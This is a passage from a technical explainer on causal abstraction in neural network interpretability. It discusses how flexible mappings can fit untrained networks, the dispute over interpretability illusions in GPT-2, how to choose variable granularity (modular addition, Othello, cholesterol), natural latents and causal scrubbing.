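During a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source input while a spare coordinate still identifies the base input. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the mapping may convert it back into any activations. The two coordinates together determine the algorithm's prediction. By output-surjectivity, some activations make the network give that prediction, and the proof maps the combination to such activations. Enough of them exist for each combination to have its own, which keeps the mapping reversible.

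Both algorithms can pass when tested on a network that always answers the price question correctly. For the earlier pair of inputs, the midpoint algorithm predicts "no" after a swap and the bracket algorithm predicts "yes". One mapping sends the mixture of labels to activations that produce "no", which matches the midpoint algorithm, and another sends it to activations that produce "yes", which matches the bracket algorithm. In each case, the mapping computes the answer and the network only outputs it.

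Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. Building the mapping requires complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from examples.

### Mappings learned for untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained mappings by gradient descent to see what is possible in practice. The most flexible mappings were reversible neural networks, which they made more powerful by adding layers.

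One task was to name who receives something, as in the earlier sentence about John and Mary. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the model outputs the other name. The experiments used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learned the task. With random weights, none of the four can do it, yet the flexible mapping reached an IIA of 100% for all of them.

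These results go beyond the theorem, since a network with random weights doesn't meet the last assumption. The mapping had evidently learned the task itself. However, when they repeated the experiment on five separately trained copies of the largest model, they found no good mapping for one copy, which they attributed to poor training of the mapping.

The other main task was comparing two pairs, on a small network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network holds the two results. With the flexible mapping, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. The flexible mapping scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

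One algorithm, whose only variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% under every kind of mapping, although the theorem implies that a perfect mapping exists. The trained network still held the information, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs produced the same activations. But it gave inputs with the same two comparison results very similar activations. In the third layer, the nearest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, while the nearest inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart. The mapping did not have enough capacity to separate inputs with the same results. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those same swaps, presumably by memorising them.

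### Restricting the mapping to neurons or to linear subspaces

The strictest approach is to map each variable onto whole neurons. The mapping can then do little computing of its own, but it can miss a variable that the network spreads across neurons, as in the rotated "*p* and *q*" network described earlier.

Researchers disagree about whether neurons deserve this special status. Sutter and colleagues note that much interpretability research finds neurons that respond to several concepts. The evidence in favor is mostly indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with particular neurons. However, work from 2015 showed that one neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information.

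Even where single neurons are meaningful, a variable may be spread across many neurons that perform the same function, as with the 28 addition neurons in Llama. Mapping the variable onto neurons would then require finding the right group among an enormous number of possible groups.

Researchers usually compromise by mapping variables onto linear subspaces. The next operation in a network often begins by multiplying and adding activations, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. The proof above also fails if the map must be a rotation, because a rotation can't map each mixture of base and source independently.

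The restriction to linear mappings can still produce false negatives. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and the order of magnitude along that direction encodes its position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no subspace holds "the symbol in third place". Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear mapping. This somewhat supports the restriction, although most researchers have looked only with linear methods.

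### The dispute over misleading subspaces

Linear mappings can also produce false positives, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third transmits the number.

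Suppose we now swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches the source, even though the third unit, which normally carries the number, has not changed. The swap works because the difference in the first, "disconnected" unit activates the second, "dormant" one.

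Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives something. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on whether the first or second name is repeated. An MLP layer lies between these heads and the ones that use the information, but it seemed to play no part. The layer has 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output.

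They used DAS to find one direction for the variable in this MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Their main measure was the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removes. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect.

| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed |
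|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the MLP layer, swapping the direction has a large effect only if its disconnected part is included, and replacing the whole layer has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this swap creates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but that the direction in the residual stream is genuine.

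Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, Makelov and colleagues call the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), the faithful one. Most of this direction is disconnected by the test's definition, because raising the third unit by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that direction changes the output from 1 to only 1.8.

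This argument depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. The formula for a swap assumes a vector of length 1. If we rescale the remainder to that length, the swap gives the full 5, so the faithful direction no longer fails the test. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one combination of the hidden units affects the output. The three-unit network is therefore a poor place to try out the test, whichever side is right about GPT-2.

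Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are artificial in this network. If we rotate the coordinates of its hidden layer suitably, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the number. They argue that the same change of coordinates would be much less natural in GPT-2, because it would have to mix the activations of different components.

The two sides agree about the GPT-2 measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They count 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, for instance when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such shifts matter because several components often contribute to one answer, and three shifts of this size would reverse it.

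A researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled in this case, but someone studying partial contributions would take the 46.7% seriously and could be misled. The result for the whole layer is the best evidence against the MLP direction. If the layer normally passed on the position of the name, replacing all its activations should have transferred that position too, unless two of its subspaces cancel each other out. Comparing a subspace with the component that contains it is an easy check, and researchers can do it without settling what counts as an illusion. Geiger, who had signed the reply, later joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author on the conference version of their paper.

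The reply also shows why mapping a variable onto a single component can fail. In the attention layer where the position of the name emerges, DAS scored 0% on every head alone, less than 20% on the two most important heads together, and about 48% on the combined output of all the heads.

Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by always producing the source's answer, so passing doesn't show how the model retrieves facts in general. A learned mapping needs to be trained on many examples and tested on different ones.

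### Simpler mappings and new inputs

Limiting the mapping's complexity is less drastic than requiring it to be linear. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer mapping reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including the start, although the model began to do the task only around step 3,000. One- and two-layer mappings reached perfect IIA later in training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only by the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

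So the complexity a mapping needs can reveal something about the network even when success alone does not. But there is no principled limit on how complex a mapping may be. Probes raised the same problem, because a powerful probe can memorise the property it is meant to detect. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its size, but did not settle on a standard. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

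An untrained network at least provides a baseline. If a mapping of a given complexity scores just as well on the untrained network, its score on the trained one is no evidence of what the network has learned.

Another check is to test the mapping on new inputs. The main experiments on Pythia used new test sentences but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the flexible mapping no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a rotation worked reasonably well.

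This is the clearest separation between trained and untrained networks in the study, and it required no limit on the mapping. It did require testing on new names, because new sentences with familiar names had not been enough. A flexible mapping that transfers to new names could still be performing part of the computation itself, so the test doesn't establish that the algorithm is the right one.

### One system with two sets of variables

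Geiger and colleagues take a different approach to the theorem, accepting that a network implements every algorithm that some mapping fits but denying that all of those algorithms explain its behaviour equally well.

They illustrate the problem with a system that solves the two-pairs task in an odd way. One variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. Another, $D_2$, computes the whole answer directly from the four objects, and the output copies $D_2$. We can nevertheless redescribe the system with the variables of the usual algorithm by letting $B_1$ be $D_1$ and letting $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

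| First pair | Second pair | $D_1$ | $D_2$ (the answer) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match | Differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Differ | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differ | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, $B_2$ records whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" exactly when $B_1 = B_2$. The redescription is reversible, so it loses no information. But when we intervene to set $B_1$ to 1, we fix only one variable in the usual algorithm, whereas in the odd system we fix $D_1$ at 1 and replace the rule for $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair.

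Most people would deny that this system compares the two pairs separately and then combines the results. Geiger and colleagues share the intuition but trace it to what we want from explanations. If we only wanted to control one system on a fixed list of inputs, the redescription would be enough, since it specifies which operations produce which results. But usually we have seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after further training.

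They give the example of a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as soon as the child can tell up from down, because the same steps would work on the new objects. A mapping that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect that success. On their view, linear mappings should be preferred to the extent that they support such predictions, and the best restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks.

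The drawback of this position is that no single fact settles which algorithm a network "really" runs. Two researchers who care about different ranges of new inputs could reasonably prefer different algorithms. But the position replaces an argument about which mappings are natural with a question that experiments can answer.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their method, described earlier, inserts an algorithm's variables into other runs to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested ten kinds of unfamiliar input, two for each of five tasks. Inserting the variables gave the best predictions for eight of the ten.

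The table compares this method with two others on two tasks. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Who receives it, familiar | Who receives it, names in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
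| A probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Inserting the algorithm's variables | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe gave the best predictions on familiar prices. With the new currency format, it lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the method based on the algorithm's variables lost little. Geiger and colleagues would expect this pattern if the boundary algorithm describes what the model does with prices in general. The advantage is smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, the model's confidence scored 0.810 and the inserted variables scored 0.785.

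Mappings with higher IIA generally predicted better, but this no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some activations in early layers had strong, predictable effects when swapped but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model computes them easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two mappings have similar IIA, we should choose the one that predicts better.

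They used DAS with rotations throughout, so their results show that linear mappings can pass this kind of test, but don't show that more flexible ones fail it. They also used one established algorithm for each task and did not compare it with alternatives. A direct test of the proposal would fit the boundary and midpoint algorithms to familiar prices, each with simple and flexible mappings, and compare how well the four combinations predict the model's answers in lira.

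## Choosing how coarse or fine the variables should be

After settling which mappings to allow, researchers still have to choose the high-level model's granularity, or level of detail. This includes how many variables the model has, how many values they take, and which units of the network they stand for. A poor choice can make a correct hypothesis fail its test, or make two teams disagree about a network when they are only describing it in different detail.

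### What "coarser" means

Causal abstraction can relate two high-level models, as well as a high-level model and a network. We can therefore define one high-level model as coarser than another if it is a causal abstraction of the other. (Every model is an abstraction of itself, so strictly this means "at least as coarse".) In the price task, the left-boundary algorithm is coarser than the left-and-right-boundary algorithm. We get the first from the second by dropping $R$, the check of the upper limit, and having the answer's rule compare the price with that limit directly. Setting $L$ to true or false then has the same effect on the answer in both. The midpoint algorithm is neither coarser nor finer than these two, because its midpoint has no counterpart in them and it has no variable corresponding to $L$.

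The finest high-level model of a network is the network itself, with one variable for every unit. The coarsest is a table that lists the output for each input and has no variables in between. Both are perfectly accurate, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them. For Alpaca, the finest model has 7 billion weights, and the only way to find out what an intervention would do is to run it. The table would need about 250 million rows to cover every price and pair of limits in the experiment. It couldn't predict the effect of an intervention inside the network, or the output for a price of 12.00, which isn't in the table. A useful explanation has to be small enough to reason with and still predict results that haven't already been recorded.

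### Variables, values and units

Researchers can separately vary the number of variables, the values each variable can take, and the unit of the model in which they look for it. Adding $R$ to the left-boundary algorithm changes the number of variables. Recording how far the price is above the lower limit, instead of whether it is above, changes the values. Looking for $L$ in an attention head, or in a whole layer at one token position, instead of in a single neuron changes the unit but not the variables or rules.

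Whether a test succeeds can depend on the unit chosen. In GPT-2, for example, DAS could not find the position of a name in any single attention head, but partly found it in the combined output of all the heads in the layer. Sometimes no fixed unit is right. In a comment on the post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth describes a system that stores a list of values in shuffled order and a variable that records the order. A high-level model with the values in their original order predicts the system correctly, but no fixed place in the system holds the first value. Text presents a similar problem, since the second name in a story may be the fourth word of one prompt and the ninth of another. Fixed prompt templates avoid this problem, but they test the hypothesis on less varied text.

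Researchers can use much larger units when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose the sentence as their unit in *Thought Anchors*. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one step of reasoning, while a paragraph may combine several steps. They studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

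To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the model wrote some other sentence $T$ in its place. They kept only the continuations in which $T$ differed in meaning from $S$, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

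Here $A$ is the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ the answer without it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, doesn't detect the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the calculation. Across the dataset, the older method gives the most weight to sentences that calculate, while the resampling method gives the most to sentences that make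 a plan or express doubt, since the calculations often follow from them anyway.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures only direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking may also put the network in states it never normally reaches. Resampling avoids that problem, but it treats all sentences with similar meanings as having the same value, which is safe only if the wording doesn't affect what follows.

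### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition is addition that starts again from 0 at some number $p$, as hours do on a clock. With $p = 12$, 8 + 6 is 2. Llama mostly doesn't add using the circle of months discussed earlier, but small networks trained only on modular addition do use circles to add. Researchers have described this process at several levels of detail.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed the algorithm now known as the "clock". It has three steps, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers round the circle:

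1. Place each input on the circle, $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ at $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. Add the angles with the identities $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

Their main network, with $p = 113$, does this for five frequencies $k$ and adds the scores. Removing these five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing its scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines also reduced its error.

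Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to do something else. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "slices" that contains the midpoint. The score becomes

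$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Step 2 of the clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm requires only an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU units.

The two algorithms differ even on pairs with the same sum. The table uses $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, and compares the right answer, 8, with its neighbour, 9.

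| Inputs | Clock score for 8 | Clock score for 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pizza algorithm fails completely on 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but 1 and 7 sum to 8 while 2 and 8 sum to 10, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite but some nearly are. A pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when they restricted it to one circle and 91.4% with three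 circles.

That network had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The clock formula predicts that the right answer's score does not depend on the difference between the inputs, and a network with ordinary attention showed no clear dependence.

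### A more abstract algorithm that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both kinds of network carry out one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets.

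Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller divisors in this way, but circles with different spacings can do a similar job. Two of the circles in the pizza network had $k = 17$ and $k = 3$. Neighbouring numbers differ by 7 on the first and by 20 on the second. Suppose the answer is 15. Neurons for the first circle might narrow it to 1, 8, 15, 22 or 29, and neurons for the second to 34, 54, 15, 35 or 55. Only 15 is in both lists. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an "approximate coset". Real neurons respond to longer runs, and most strongly near the middle, so the network adds up their responses instead of taking a strict overlap.

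The abstract algorithm leaves open how the neurons for each circle find the right run, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. It still makes a prediction of its own, that the number of circles needed should grow only with the logarithm of $n$, the number at which the addition starts again. If the $m$ circles have randomly chosen spacings, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

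$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five circles are enough for $n = 59$, and seven for $n = 590$. The number of circles did grow roughly logarithmically with $n$ in trained networks that had more than one hidden layer or that learned their own representation of the input numbers. Networks with neither feature used about $n/2$ circles, one for every possible spacing.

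The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker than it sounds, because any neuron whose input rises and falls as a single wave round a circle satisfies the definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Most of the support therefore comes from showing that neurons do follow such waves. First-layer neurons did so in every type of network, and replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact. This rules out that the networks memorised the answers, but it is compatible with many ways of combining $a$ and $b$.

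### Whether the dispute was about the network

McCracken and colleagues attribute much of the earlier disagreement to researchers not distinguishing levels of description. That can't explain all of it, because some of the same researchers later challenged the facts. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to its neurons one circle at a time. For the circle they show, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza, whereas the clock's step 2 would have put them on the rim. After comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the clock does not occur naturally in practice.

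Their own measurements suggest that a smaller difference remains. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum itself. An older measure, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each input, still separated the two types of network clearly, though not in every case. Zhong and colleagues had also found that restricting the pizza network to one circle reduced its accuracy to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

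Experiments can settle part of the disagreement, namely whether the network's activations after attention depend on $a - b$ as well as $a + b$. The choice of variables determines whether such a dependence makes two algorithms or one. If the only intermediate variable is the sum, and we look only at which answer gets the highest score, a clock and a pizza with enough circles both fit. If the intermediate variable is the midpoint, or we also want to predict the size of the scores, only the pizza fits. Researchers still use several descriptions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a majority vote among frequencies, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses the clock's cosine score to summarise earlier work.

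### "Black or white" and "mine or yours"

A high-level model can have the right number of variables and still fail because their values are wrong. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by turning them over. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. The obvious high-level variables are the 64 squares, each black, white or empty. Non-linear probes read these values from the activations much better than linear ones, which suggested that the network stores the board in a non-linear form.

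*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the 64 variables but changed their values to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. The accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6% at the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% that non-linear probes reached for black and white.

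A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If the network stores "mine" and "yours" at opposite ends of one direction, black discs switch ends each time the turn changes, so no single direction separates black from white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that "mine or yours" is also the more natural choice for the task, since the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent.

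Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses these values. They added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they changed the owner of a disc, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the earlier non-linear method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found that seven language models trained on Othello moves also learn the layout of the board.

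The two sets of values are equally coarse, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. But the choice between them determined whether a linear mapping worked. A researcher whose linear mapping fails should therefore try other values before allowing a more flexible mapping, which carries a greater risk of false positives.

The network may also need less than a complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use the board as well.

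### Consistent effects

A variable can be too coarse to have a definite effect. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. A total of 200 could mean 160 of LDL and 40 of HDL, or 130 and 70, and the risks would differ. Two studies that raise total cholesterol through different diets can therefore get opposite results even if neither is mistaken. The post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* uses this case to explain a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017, that setting a high-level variable to a value should have the same effect however we bring that value about at the lower level.

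The condition explains why the two readers of "it compares the price with the lower limit first" were proposing rival algorithms. If the network uses the second reader's $D$ (how far the price is above the lower limit), the first reader's $L$ (whether the price reaches that limit) has no consistent effect. A small positive $D$ gives "yes" and one larger than the gap between the limits gives "no", but both count as "true" for $L$, so $L$ isn't just a coarser version of $D$. The sum has the same problem in a pizza network with only one circle, where 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both make 8 but only the first produces a usable score.

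People often use variables that fail the condition, or can't check whether they do. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, propose treating such a variable as a mixture of its lower-level versions. In their example, two cheap insurance plans have claim approval rates of 90% and 10%, so "buying a cheap plan" has no single effect. One company sells the better plan to 80% of its cheap-plan customers and the other sells it to 20%, so the approval rates for these customers are 74% and 26%. We can still use "cheap" as a variable if we state the mixture.

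An IIA hides a similar mixture because it averages over the source inputs the researcher sampled. A variable could score well because most of those sources realise it in one way, but fail on a dataset where another way is common. Reporting the score separately for each kind of source would reveal this. The usual remedy is to split the variable, as doctors split cholesterol into LDL and HDL.

A consistency test can show that a variable is too coarse, but never that it is too fine. The complete network always passes the test because each of its states can come about in only one way.

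### Proportionality and purpose

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, a criterion that also rules out too much detail. A pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "It was red" is the proportional explanation. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "it was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked at blue. James Woodward later put the idea in terms of interventions: a description of the cause should specify when each alternative effect would occur, and include only details that make a difference to the effect.

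For a network, this suggests choosing the coarsest variable whose effects are consistent. If every price above the lower limit has the same effect on the rest of the computation, we should use $L$ and ignore the exact difference. But if we apply this criterion to the whole task, it selects "the price is within both limits", which is the same as the answer. Proportionality is therefore more useful for choosing the variable at each step, once we have decided which steps to distinguish.

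The right level of detail also depends on which effect we want to explain. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total. In modular addition, the sum has the right amount of detail to explain which answer the network chooses, but explaining how far that answer leads the others requires the midpoint. An engineer repairing a calculation may need attention heads as variables, while someone looking for where a long solution went wrong may do better with sentences.

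A purpose can justify choosing the less accurate of two models. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares two pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. A high-level model with this exception built in would fit perfectly. The simpler model without it gets that case wrong, but it lets us describe the network as making a mistake, and it may predict more if later training corrects that mistake. This argument is reasonable when exceptions are rare and have no pattern, but if they have a pattern, the simpler model is probably missing a variable.

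### Variables that different observers must share

If the right variables depend on our purposes, we might worry that a network's variables and ours have no reason to match. John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to identify variables that different observers would arrive at anyway. They consider data that come in several parts, and call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

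- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, the parts give no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the variable from any one part. (A weaker version allows us to use all the parts but one.)

Suppose the data are two photographs of the same playing card, taken in unrelated settings. The card's identity meets both conditions, because we can read it from either photograph, and once we know it, the first photograph doesn't help us predict the second.

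The main result has a short proof in the exact case. Suppose Alice's variable $A$ can be read from either photograph, and Bob's variable $B$ meets the mediation condition. Once we fix $B$, the first photograph gives no information about the second. But both photographs reveal $A$, so the first would give information about the second if $A$ could still vary. Fixing $B$ must therefore fix $A$ too, so $B$ contains all the information in $A$. If both variables are natural latents, each meets both conditions, so the argument also works in reverse and the two variables are the same apart from their labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions for conditions that hold only approximately.

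This would be a good reason to expect some human concepts inside a network trained on human data, but the assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about the data and divide the data into the same parts. Many datasets also have no natural latent. For instance, if two weather forecasters agree on 80% of days, there may be no variable that we can read from each forecast separately and that also accounts for all of their agreement.

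The result is also about variables that explain data, whereas many variables in an algorithm are steps in a calculation. A list of sums, for example, doesn't require a network to compute a midpoint. And because natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, they can't help us choose between "black or white" and "mine or yours". Given whose turn it is, both labellings contain the same information about the board, but a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly only with "mine or yours".

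## Revising a hypothesis from the inputs where it fails

The first formal version of a hypothesis usually succeeds only partly, with an IIA between chance and 1. Circuits have the same problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask how to interpret a hypothesis for which 70% of the swaps succeed. It could be mostly right, or it could be a misleading account whose predictions often match the network's outputs.

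Several situations can produce the same 70%. The network may follow the algorithm on some inputs and do something else on the rest. The chosen activations may carry only part of the variable. The algorithm may be right but the mapping poor. Or the network may make ordinary mistakes that no correct algorithm would predict, as Alpaca did on 15% of the price questions. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases by examining which swaps failed, but not from the average alone.

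### Causal scrubbing and induction heads

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022), an early method for revising hypotheses step by step. A hypothesis in this method consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed interpretation, and a rule that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. A match means only that two inputs with the same value at the interpretation's node are hypothesised to be interchangeable at the network's node. The rule doesn't translate activations into values, as a mapping in causal abstraction does.

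Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D records whether either check succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so replacing A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should not harm the network's performance. Anything the hypothesis leaves out, such as the third number, may come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, simultaneously making every replacement the hypothesis permits.

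An interchange intervention usually changes a variable's value and tests whether the network produces the new output that the hypothesis predicts. Causal scrubbing instead keeps the value, changes everything that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis, and tests whether the network does as well as before.

Redwood applied the method to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and now breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". An induction head attends to the token after the earlier "urs" and raises the probability of "ley". An attention head finds the right position by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one. It then copies a "value" from the positions that match.

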